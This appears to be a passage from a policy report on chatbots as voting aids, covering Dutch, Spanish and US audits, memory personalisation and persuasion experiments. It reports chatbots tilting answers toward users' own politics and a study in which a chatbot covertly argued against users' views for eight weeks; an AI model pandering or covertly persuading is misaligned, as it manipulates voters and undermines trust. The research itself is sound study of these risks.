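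### The Dutch test of October 2025

The authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published its results eight days before the vote. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *Fact check*, it used 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ask ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, for voting advice. It compared the answers with those of two established Dutch voting tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Users of these tools answer about 30 questions, and the tools calculate which parties are closest to their answers.

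Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour, in over 56 percent of cases. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA. The liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the Calvinist SGP and DENK, which campaigns against discrimination, almost never came first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

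One chatbot, unnamed in the AP's press release, chose one of the two leading parties in more than 80 percent of cases. If all four chatbots answered the same number of profiles, the other three averaged about 48 percent. The DSA's duties apply to each service separately, so an auditor of ChatGPT would need ChatGPT's own figure.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project at the AP, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on the left and one on the right had "sucked up" the votes in their part of the spectrum. He said this happens because language models predict likely text, so when a profile places the voter towards one end of the spectrum, a prominent party from that end is a safe prediction. He added that models can fail to distinguish parties that agree on most issues.

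A small preference in the model could be enough to produce this result. For left-wing profiles, the model might assign GroenLinks-PvdA only a slightly higher probability than the Socialists or the Party for the Animals. If it nearly always ranks the most probable party first, voters for all three parties get the same recommendation.

Fame alone does not explain which parties the chatbots chose. JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little press coverage, came up surprisingly often. The VVD supplied the prime minister from 2010 to 2024 but seldom came first, and the CDA, which has also led several governments, hardly appeared. The AP found that the chatbots underrepresented the political centre. Perhaps they reduce a profile to a point on a left–right scale and then look for a party that is clearly on that side. Researchers could test this with the AP's data, for example by checking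 which parties the chatbots recommended to voters who were left-wing on the economy and conservative on social questions.

### Two benchmarks for the same result

According to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025), 15 parties held seats in the 150-member parliament, counting GroenLinks-PvdA as one. Each party had the same number of profiles, so a chatbot that matched every profile correctly would put each party first in about 6.7 percent of its answers. Opinion polls, a different benchmark, gave the two blocs together just over a third of the vote, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* (2025).

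| Benchmark | Expected share for PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together | Excess in the chatbots' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched profiles, 15 parties | 13% | 43 points |
| Opinion polls, October 2025 | Just over a third | About 22 points |

On the first benchmark, at least 43 of every 100 recommendations were wrong, even if every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile got the right party. That means the chatbots matched about half of the other 13 parties' profiles to one of these two. The exact number of parties makes little difference, since the minimum would still be 39 of every 100 if the AP had tested only 12.

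The skew is roughly half as large when measured against polls, so a defender of the chatbots could say that they merely exaggerated the popularity of popular parties. But a voter who asks which party fits her views is not asking how many people share them. A chatbot that matched every profile perfectly would give the two blocs 13 percent of its recommendations, and the poll benchmark would show it underrepresenting them by more than 20 points.

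Polls also change late in a campaign. NKO's *Veelstemmig*, a report on the Dutch national election survey, found that 40 percent of voters chose a party only in the last few days or on election day. D66 did well among them and became the largest party. A chatbot relying on mid-October polls would have been out of date when many of these voters decided.

Polls can help estimate how many real users would get bad advice. The AP's test gives the SGP as many profiles as the PVV, although far fewer people vote for it. If chatbot users support the parties in the same proportions as the polls, just under two thirds of them match one of the 13 parties other than the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA. If the chatbots recommend one of those two parties to about half of these users, as in the test, they would misdirect roughly a third of all users. This calculation uses the polls only to weight the profiles, and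 the correct answer for each profile is still the party that matches it.

### How good a standard are the voting tools?

In its comparison, the AP treats Kieskompas and StemWijzer as reliable, describing their results as based on a balanced analysis and a transparent, verifiable interpretation of party positions. Transparency is an advantage over a chatbot because users can look up why a party ranked near the top. It also lets outsiders find mistakes, though it does not prevent them.

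The makers of these tests have to choose about 30 questions from everything the parties disagree about, and a different selection could put a different party first. A neutral answer may mean that the user has a considered middle position or has never thought about the matter. Two people can agree with the same statement for different reasons. Some users do not understand every statement, and Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that these users end up clicking at random. The tests also leave out much of what people vote on, such as whether they trust a party's leader or want to influence which coalition forms.

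Since the two tools use different questions, they will sometimes recommend different parties to the same person. It would help to know how often they agree on the AP's profiles. If they chose the same first party for 70 percent of the profiles, it would be unreasonable to expect a chatbot to agree with either tool much more often.

The AP points out that the tools do not give voting advice. They show users where the parties stand relative to one another and which parties fit them best, and users can also look at their second and third matches. The AP's main figures count only the chatbots' first choices. If a chatbot ranked the matching party a close second and explained why, those figures would overstate the harm to the voter.

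Some independent evidence suggests that voting-advice tools help their users. Utrecht University's *Hulp bij de stemhulp*, a guide based on research by the communication scientist Bregje Holleman, reports that people feel better informed and are more likely to vote after using one. This does not establish that the tools match each person with the right party.

All these doubts matter most for voters who fall between two parties. They barely affect the AP's most damaging finding, that the chatbots almost never named the BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK even when the profile matched one of them exactly. Someone who agrees with the CDA on every question fits the CDA by any sensible method. (If the AP built such profiles from the parties' own answers to the tools, the tools would find the right party by design. Their success would then prove little, but the chatbots' failure would be just as serious.)

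The profiles are less realistic than the benchmark. Few people give a chatbot their views on 30 subjects. They mention a few, such as rents and immigration, and ask whom to vote for, and a good chatbot would ask some questions before answering. Real advice could therefore be worse than in the test, because the chatbot has less information, or better, because it can ask for more. The 200 profiles for each party also resemble one another, so they provide less information than 200 unrelated voters would, but this could not produce an excess of 43 points. The models tested are more than a year old, and their successors may do better or worse.

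A Danish team used a different method and also found the models biased and unsuitable for political advice. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues tested models from several families, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, without giving them special background information (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). Their result makes it less likely that the AP's profiles caused the Dutch result.

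How many voters ask chatbots for voting advice is uncertain. De León, Votta and colleagues report a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the 2025 election, in which one in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool about candidates, parties or election issues. The share was 17.2 percent among those aged 18 to 34 and 5.9 percent among those 55 and older. The researchers extrapolate to about 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the electorate would be about 1.3 million. The survey question also covered general information about the election, so probably fewer people want a chatbot to pick a party.

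### The official response

The AP called on providers to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. It had done the study as the Netherlands' coordinating supervisor of AI and algorithms, and could not order the companies to do this. The interior ministry then started talks with them. By 4 March 2026, officials had spoken to Anthropic and OpenAI about their responsibility for protecting public debate and elections, according to *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen*, a letter to parliament from the interior minister (Heerma, 2026). The letter reports no commitments from either company. The ministry did confirm an existing arrangement with Google, under which its search engine refers voters to the government's election website.

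For the next vote, the municipal elections of 18 March 2026, the AP tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot. Fewer than 1 percent of their recommendations named a specific local party, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the email provider Beeble. Local parties without any national organisation often win a large part of the vote in Dutch towns. A 12 March headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page reports the same main finding as Beeble.

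In 2025, the models mainly failed to distinguish between parties about which they must have had plenty of text. A party that exists in only one town, by contrast, may hardly appear in the training data, so the model falls back on national parties. Training the model to be more even-handed between left and right would not fix this. The chatbot would have to search the web for the official list of candidates in the user's municipality and read the local programmes. The DSA covers ChatGPT's search answers on every reading of the designation, so this fault is within its scope.

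Small developers had meanwhile built their own AI voting aids for the municipal elections. Local media reported that some recommended parties that did not exist or were not standing. One aid, keus.nl, was built on Claude. Its maker took it offline and called it an interesting experiment with too many flaws, according to the Ministerie van BZK's published internal memo *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

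The media reports led to written questions in parliament, which the minister answered on 13 March. In *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), he said that national law does not yet provide enough basis to regulate chatbots as voting aids. No Dutch body has the power to act against an AI voting aid that is unreliable or opaque. The government had deliberately stayed away from voting aids because it is supposed to be neutral in election debates, but it was now investigating whether it should have a role. For stricter rules, he pointed to the AI Act's high-risk category for systems meant to influence votes.

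The DSA fills part of this gap. In December 2025 the Dutch regulator for the DSA, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, asked the relevant very large platforms and search engines to review how they had handled the parliamentary election and to publish a version of the review. Heerma writes that all of them had replied by March, though some had not finished. OpenAI did not have these duties because the Commission had not yet designated ChatGPT. ChatGPT will be designated by the time of the Dutch provincial elections due in March 2027. However, the Commission will hold the power to enforce the duty to assess systemic risks, and a site such as keus.nl will never have enough users to be designated.

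### The Spanish study

The Spanish researchers, Ferran Lalueza and Cristina Aced of the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) and Víctor Gil of the company Science4Insights, tested chatbots in January 2026 and again before the general election of 29 November. They wrote 61 questions about Spaniards' main worries in state polling institute surveys, such as housing, immigration and healthcare. One question was which party had the most solid approach to housing. They put each question once to each chatbot in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, which gave 244 answers per chatbot and 1,464 in the November round.

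The voters in these questions have a concern but no views, so no party matches them and a tester could not mark any answer as correct. The study can show how often each chatbot chooses a party and which parties it chooses.

| Assistant | Answers that recommended a party, January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| ChatGPT | 43.2% | 14.3% |
| Gemini | Under 10% | Under 1% |
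| Claude | – | Under 1% |
| Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | – | Under 3% |
| Copilot and Perplexity | Under 10% | – |

The January figures come from UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* and the November ones from Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). With 244 answers in each round, chance could produce a difference of up to about 9 points, and possibly more because the four translations of a question are not fully independent. Grok's rise of 5 points could therefore easily be chance, but ChatGPT's fall of 29 points is far too large. Gil thinks the providers clearly intend to avoid taking sides so that nobody accuses them of manipulation.

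In November, 10.2 percent of all answers recommended a party directly. Another 7.7 percent came close by listing several options according to the user's priorities. The remaining 82.2 percent described the parties without favouring one, mentioned no party, or refused to answer.

Only 149 answers made a recommendation, about 99 of them from Grok and 35 from ChatGPT. Some answers recommended more than one party, which brought the total to 280 recommendations. The three left-wing parties received 47 percent of these (the Socialists 23.6 percent, Sumar 16.1 and Podemos 7.5), and the two right-wing parties received 26 percent (the conservative People's Party 15.7 percent and the far-right Vox 10.4).

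That is a lean to the left when measured against an even split between the two sides, and the researchers found a "clear progressive bias" in January. It is less certain that an auditor would count this as skew. If each of these five parties received an equal share of the recommendations, the left would get more than half because it has three of the parties. For questions such as "which party handles immigration best?", the benchmark could also be the party that voters trust most on that subject, which would vary by question.

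The count also gives an answer that recommends four parties four times the weight of an answer that firmly backs one, although the single-party answer is more likely to affect a vote. Splitting each answer's weight equally among the parties it recommends would correct this.

The People's Party and Vox received a larger share of the recommendations in November than in January. Some of this shift could have come from a change in how many recommendations each chatbot supplied, even if neither chatbot's preferences had changed. ChatGPT strongly favoured the Socialists, while Grok spread its recommendations more evenly and gave the Socialists and the People's Party about 20 percent each. ChatGPT supplied more of the answers that recommended a party in January, but Grok supplied almost three times as many as ChatGPT in November, so its recommendations dominated the total. Lalueza calls this factor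 significant but says it cannot explain the whole change. Separate party shares for each chatbot would show how much of the change it explains, and the DSA would require them in any case.

The language of the question also affected the answers. In January, answers to questions in Catalan named 4.78 parties on average, compared with 3.82 for questions in Spanish. The Catalan parties ERC and Junts appeared more often in Catalan, the Basque parties EH Bildu and PNV in Basque, and the Galician party BNG in Galician. This is partly sensible, since someone who writes in Catalan probably lives where ERC is on the ballot. But many people in Barcelona write in Spanish and can also vote for ERC, so the chatbot would do better to ask where the user votes. Article 34(2) requires providers to consider linguistic differences, and a provider could measure this one with a few hundred questions.

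### Does declining to recommend remove the skew?

Whenever a chatbot declines to name a party, it avoids the error that the AP measured, such as sending CDA voters to the PVV. ChatGPT's change between January and November indicates that a large provider can move a long way toward declining within a year.

Declining to recommend a party may not remove skew from how a chatbot describes the parties. If a voter asks which party is best on housing, the chatbot might reply that it cannot choose for her, but that party A suits people who want affordable homes and party B suits people who want to protect landlords' profits. It has recommended neither party, but most readers will know which one it made look better. A fairer answer would say that A wants to cap rents and B wants to build more, and would give each side's reasons. Both answers would fall into the same category in the Spanish study.

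Aced argues that answers that stop short of a recommendation can still guide a decision by linking the user's priorities to particular parties. ChatGPT gave answers of this kind in 20 percent of cases, more than any other assistant and more often than it recommended a party outright. Together, the two kinds made up about a third of its answers. The number of parties named also matters, because an answer can't direct the reader to a party it omits, whether or not it endorses another. In January, Copilot and Perplexity almost never made recommendations but named only two or three parties per answer, while Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT named about five.

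A chatbot can mention a party without favouring it. In January the chatbots often mentioned Vox, but it received less than 6 percent of the explicit recommendations. Once a chatbot stops recommending parties, an auditor can examine only its mentions of them and the wording of those mentions. The lean would then be harder to detect, whether it had shrunk or stayed the same.

Most of the Spanish answers also contained a disclaimer about impartiality, including many that went on to favour a party. Claude, for example, said it could not identify the best party because that depends on ideological criteria. This is true, and useful in a balanced answer, but it makes an answer that favours a party worse because it gives readers a reason to be less critical.

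Nobody has yet reported whether the roughly 1,200 answers in the November data that made no recommendation favour particular parties. Researchers could test this by showing each answer to a politically mixed group of readers and asking which party it makes look best. If the readers' choices showed no pattern, declining to recommend a party would have removed most of the skew, but if they kept picking the Socialists, the skew would have survived in how the answers were framed.

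### Declining as a measure under Article 35

Measures under Article 35 must be effective and proportionate. A provider whose chatbot failed a test like the AP's could reasonably stop it from picking parties, which would be effective against wrong matches. If the provider had also identified a risk of one-sided descriptions, it would need a second measure for that risk, with its own evidence.

Proportionality depends on how much the chatbot refuses to answer. The voter loses little if it declines to choose a party but still explains what each one proposes. If it refuses to discuss the election at all, she loses access to lawful information, and the provider would have to justify that. The Spanish test counts both kinds of refusal as answers without a recommendation, so a provider could not use a figure such as 82 percent to show that its measure was proportionate.

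Van der Burgt compares voting advice with questions about mental health and improvised weapons, for which chatbots already tell users that they may not help. The comparison is weak because instructions for a weapon are dangerous even when correct, whereas correct voting advice is close to what StemWijzer offers with general approval. Inaccuracy is a much better reason to decline, but it could disappear in newer models. A provider that blocks voting advice because its chatbot recommends the wrong party should repeat the matching test with each new model and reconsider the block if the results are good enough.

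A provider could also try less restrictive measures, the simplest of which is to send users to a voting tool if one exists for the election. Another is to limit the sources the chatbot draws on. Before Germany's 2025 election, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat, which answers questions about the parties from their manifestos. It attributes each claim to the party and tells the user when a party has not addressed a subject. Schimpf concedes that a determined user can still push it into a biased answer. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a more tightly controlled chatbot, which uses answers researchers wrote in advance to explain difficult terms in a Dutch voting tool's statements.

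Such explanations may be most useful to people who find ordinary voting-advice tools hard to use. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and felt better informed afterwards. He advises voters to ask chatbots about parties rather than for a recommendation. A chatbot that refused all questions related to voting would take this help away from the people who benefit most.

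The provider has to test whether the measure it chooses works in ordinary use. The Spanish researchers asked each question only once. A user who is told that the chatbot cannot choose may well reply, "Just give me one name", or ask again in Galician the next day. If the chatbot names a party on the third request, or names one party more readily than another, a test of first answers will miss it.

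## A field test of ChatGPT's personalised answers in the 2026 US midterms

The Dutch and Spanish researchers either used invented voters or told the chatbots nothing about the user. A real user's ChatGPT account may hold months of conversations, and its memory feature can draw on them even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton University tested how this memory changes political answers. Six days later they published preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), warning that the numbers may still change.

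### Separating memory from chance

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, and this information was never passed on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of questions through their own accounts. Some questions were about news or policy, such as how the tariffs had affected the country. Others were about the Senate candidates, such as where they stood on corruption, or whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

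The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, received the four answers together in random order, without being told which ones used memory. They rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). A constant political lean in a judge matters less here than in most tests because it shifts the scores in both settings equally.

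The repetition is necessary because, through chance alone, an answer with memory will usually differ from one without it even if memory has no effect. The researchers therefore calculated

M = average gap between settings − average gap within a setting

where a gap is the distance between two scores, whatever its direction. For each user and question, four pairs of answers have different settings and two pairs have the same setting. An invented example shows what the subtraction does:

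| | Scores with memory off | Scores with memory on | Gap between settings | Gap within a setting | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory has no effect | 0 or −1 | 0 or −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Memory moves every answer one point | 0 or −1 | −1 or −2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two scores in each cell are equally likely. In the first row, a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer differ by one point half the time, so without the second term, the result would be half a point of slant wrongly attributed to memory. Two answers in the same setting also differ by half a point on average, so subtracting the second term leaves zero.

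In the second row, M is only half of the true shift. Because of random variation, M tends to understate how far memory has moved the answers.

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) applied the same idea to search engines. It compared real users' results with those of control accounts to remove the noise, and concluded that personalisation changed 11.7 percent of Google's results and 15.8 percent of Bing's.

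### A small tilt towards the user's own side

In the Princeton study, M was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, which is six points wide. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, towards the participant's own party. The evidence that memory changes the slant is stronger than the evidence that it moves answers towards the participant's party. If memory had no effect, an M this large would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand studies, while a shift this large towards the participant's party would turn up almost once in twenty.

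The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so it is little evidence that memory made a difference. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources and think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the study as finding that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

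An average shift of 0.08 points could mean that every answer moves imperceptibly, or that about one answer in 36 moves by three points and the rest don't move. At least one answer did move by three points. The judges rated the answer given to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. A few large shifts would be a more serious fault than many tiny ones, and the complete results should show which pattern is closer to the truth.

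In the project's other published example, a Republican in Ohio asked whom to vote for and named prescription drug costs as the main concern. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. It again shifted towards the user's side, but this time it became more balanced. If ChatGPT's answers lean left without memory, a shift towards the user's side will make them more balanced for Republicans and less balanced for Democrats. An auditor therefore has to report the score without memory as well as the size of the shift.

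A tilt this small could still matter because a tilt caused by memory points the same way each time the same person asks, while random variation largely cancels out over a year of questions. It could also affect many people. In surveys the project cites, between 8 and 40 percent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked.

If the tilt is equally strong for both parties' supporters, it gives neither party an advantage, but people with different politics receive different accounts of the same events. Under the DSA, that looks more like a risk to civic discourse and pluralism than to the fairness of an election result.

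Some personalisation is useful, because a voter who asks which candidate suits her may want ChatGPT to remember that she rents her home and has a chronic illness. That reason does not justify telling a Republican and a Democrat different things about the effects of tariffs, yet the researchers report that memory changed the slant of its answers most on questions related to news.

Providers could treat the two kinds of request differently. Sarah Cen, who co-wrote an MIT study of chatbot answers during the 2024 campaign, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic political answer and let the conversation shape it. A provider that adopted this as a measure under Article 35 could check it with the Princeton method, since M should fall towards zero for first answers.

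The study has limits besides its size. People who agree to install a researcher's extension may differ from other users. The "off" setting removes only memory, so the model often still receives the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. The total effect of personalisation could therefore be larger than M. For the same reason, if Article 38 applies to ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI may need more than its existing memory switch to offer a version without profiling.

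### One distribution for each kind of user

Suppose a chatbot's answers average 0 on a left-right scale with memory off, but −0.5 for Democrats and +0.5 for Republicans with memory on. If the two groups are equally large, the overall average with memory on is still 0, even though nearly everyone now gets answers tilted toward their own party. An audit that used only blank accounts would also find no tilt, because those accounts have no history for the chatbot to adapt to.

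A chatbot with memory therefore has a viewpoint distribution for each kind of user, and an auditor should report these separately, along with the distance between them. Based on the Princeton figures, turning memory on would move the chatbot's answers to Democrats and Republicans about 0.17 points further apart, if both groups' answers shifted by equal amounts. The 160 participants were barely enough to detect one average shift. A European study might need 1,600 people in one country to get equally precise results for each of ten parties.

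Party is not the only characteristic worth testing. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Nick Hagar put one-sentence memories in front of six OpenAI and Anthropic models, which then answered the five midterm questions from a fixed set of search results. He ran 3,000 trials and compared each answer with one produced without any memory:

| Memory about the user | Effect on the answer's sources |
|---|---|
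| Is a Republican | First three citations moved right, as if one left-leaning source became right-leaning in every fifth answer |
| Is a Democrat | Smaller move left, possibly chance |
| Likes a named publisher | That publisher appeared among the first three citations 33–39 percentage points more often |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | Moved right about as far as for a Republican; citations of a misinformation article rose by 6.3 points |
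| Is a professor, or an estate broker | No clear effect |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

The result for Democrats may be weaker because all six models already cited more left-leaning than right-leaning publishers without any memory, which left less room to shift further left. The 6.3 points are an average across models that differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misinformation articles in 54 percent of answers to the distrustful user, up from 24 percent, while OpenAI's three models never cited them, though a model can cite these articles in order to contradict them. An auditor who sorted users only by party would miss the distrustful ones, who were the worst affected in some models.

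Hagar found clear changes in sources, but the Princeton researchers did not. The two results are compatible, because he wrote the user's politics or reading habits directly into the memory, whereas a real account's memory may include the user's job, diet and holiday plans but not their political party. He also used open test software instead of ChatGPT. This let him change one sentence and hold everything else constant, but it leaves open whether ChatGPT behaves the same way.

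### The developer interface and the product

Most audits of chatbots use an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send questions to a model. This is cheap, and a researcher can collect thousands of answers in a day. The consumer product adds hidden instructions, safety filters, its own search tools and memory.

The difference became a point of dispute shortly before the midterms. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. Convovo told the models to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

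ChatGPT made 2 recommendations in 576 answers in the Princeton test, which supports OpenAI on how often it picks a candidate. The test does not show which candidate ChatGPT would pick under pressure, because the questions allowed it to decline. A user who insists on one name may get an answer closer to Convovo's, but nobody has yet tested this in ordinary accounts.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of how chatbots respond to delusional and conspiratorial thinking, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) directly compared the API with the ChatGPT interface. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through each route. Research assistants pasted each message into the ChatGPT interface by hand. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions they used are meant for evaluating the models behind ChatGPT.

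GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and referred users to outside help about 40 times less often. GPT-5 showed somewhat more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT than through the API, but the difference was smaller than for GPT-4o. An auditor therefore cannot apply a standard correction to API results, because both the size and the direction of the error depend on the model.

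The API was not stable either. In an earlier test with the same opening prompts, in August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October under the same model name, the helpful behaviour was roughly ten times as common.

These results come from small numbers of conversations with old models, on a topic far from election advice. But Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found a similar problem on a larger scale in spring 2026. They sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chatbot interfaces, with memory and chat history switched off. The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and they were more consistent. Adding copies of the products' hidden instructions and changing the API's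 settings to mimic the products did not reliably close the gap.

Refusal rates also differ between the web versions and the API. *Dual Standards* found that the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini moderated 18 percent of answers to sensitive statements, compared with 13 percent for ChatGPT and 9 percent for Gemini through the API. A test of whether a chatbot refuses one party's supporters more often could easily be off by that much.

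The Commission designated the ChatGPT product, so OpenAI's risk assessment should rest mainly on tests of that product, at least some with memory on. API tests are still useful for finding causes, as Hagar's experiment shows. If OpenAI offers them as evidence about ChatGPT, an auditor should ask for results from a sample of the same questions run through ordinary accounts.

### What researchers in the EU could obtain

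From January 2027, vetted researchers can ask for internal ChatGPT data under Article 40(4) of the DSA. The Commission's 2025 data access rules mention two kinds of record that would help here: what individual users saw, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions of a service. If OpenAI tested its memory feature this way, its records could show how political answers differed between the groups, for far more people than Princeton could recruit.

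Ordinary conversation logs would be of limited use because they contain the answer a user received but not the one she would have received with memory off. Comparing people who use memory with people who have disabled it would confuse the effect of memory with differences between the people. Researchers would want OpenAI to rerun the same questions with memory on and off, but the company could object that Article 40(4) gives access to existing data and does not require it to run new experiments. The procedure may also be slow, as AlgorithmWatch's request to Google suggests, so a team studying the French presidential election of April 2027 should not depend on it.

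Article 40(12) is of little use for this purpose because it might at most cover conversations that users have published through shared links. Users choose which conversations to share, and readers usually cannot tell what ChatGPT had stored in memory about the user.

The privacy problem is worse than with search results or public posts, because the material that explains the slant is also the most sensitive. Columbia Journalism Review reports on an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96 percent of them without a request from the user, and 28 percent contained personal data protected by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives extra protection to data on political opinions and health. Even with names deleted, a conversation that mentions a small town, an employer and an illness may identify the user.

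OpenAI could keep the conversations inside a secure system and let researchers take away only the scores. This would protect users well, but if researchers could not read any of the answers, they could not check the AI judges or find out which facts an answer left out.

Researchers can also ask users for consent, as the Princeton team did. This requires no request under Article 40, though OpenAI could object to automated questions under its terms of use. Participants in the Princeton study read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software then removed sensitive details. These safeguards are good, but they can make the results less accurate, because the passages people most want to hide may be those in which ChatGPT relied most on personal information. Also, only the account holder consents, although her conversations may describe her family and colleagues.

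Testing with invented users avoids most of these difficulties. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) put Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning personas into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. It is unclear how closely such users resemble real ones.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, examined this with 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini and a set of mostly everyday questions. When they asked the chatbots to recommend companies, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of answers through the API but 35 percent of answers from users' own accounts. Answers to simulated users with a written profile often varied even more than those from real accounts, while answers to simulated users with a borrowed chat history varied less. Simulations therefore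 need real data for calibration. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask AI companies to supply anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones that match the overall mix of their real users' characteristics. A vetted researcher could request such profiles from OpenAI and test them in both memory settings without reading anyone's conversations.

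## Experiments on whether slanted answers change opinions

The Princeton researchers measured how memory tilts ChatGPT's answers, but not whether the tilt changed anyone's opinions. A risk assessment has to address that question because Article 34(1) requires providers to consider the severity and probability of each risk. In experiments, chatbots that openly argued for a candidate or policy produced large shifts in opinion, but an eight-week trial of hidden slant found a shift close to zero.

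### Chatbots that argue openly

Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a voter's support for a candidate can rise by three points without changing their vote.

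People who had opposed the candidate shifted more. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that likely Trump voters shifted by 3.9 points after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. The effect reached double digits in a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

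Views on policies also shifted further than views on presidential candidates in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. The difference was 2.9 points, which implies shifts of about 10 points from a conversation and 7 from a single message. A Google summary is more like a single message than a conversation, so the same slant might have less effect there than in ChatGPT.

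Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. In the first two of their four experiments, the AI moved views on British policies by about 14 points compared with a non-political chat. In the first experiment, elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, moved views by 8.3 points. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

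### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In those experiments, researchers recruited people for a political conversation and told the chatbot to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

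| Experiment | What the chatbot did | First measured shift | Shift remaining later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Argued openly for a candidate | 2–3 points on a 100-point scale | About a third after a month |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, GPT-4o | Argued for a policy position | About 10 points on a 100-point scale | 36–42% after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a policy position | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
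| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | Argued openly about a policy | 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a two-way question | – |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks | Argued covertly about the same policy | 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point | – |

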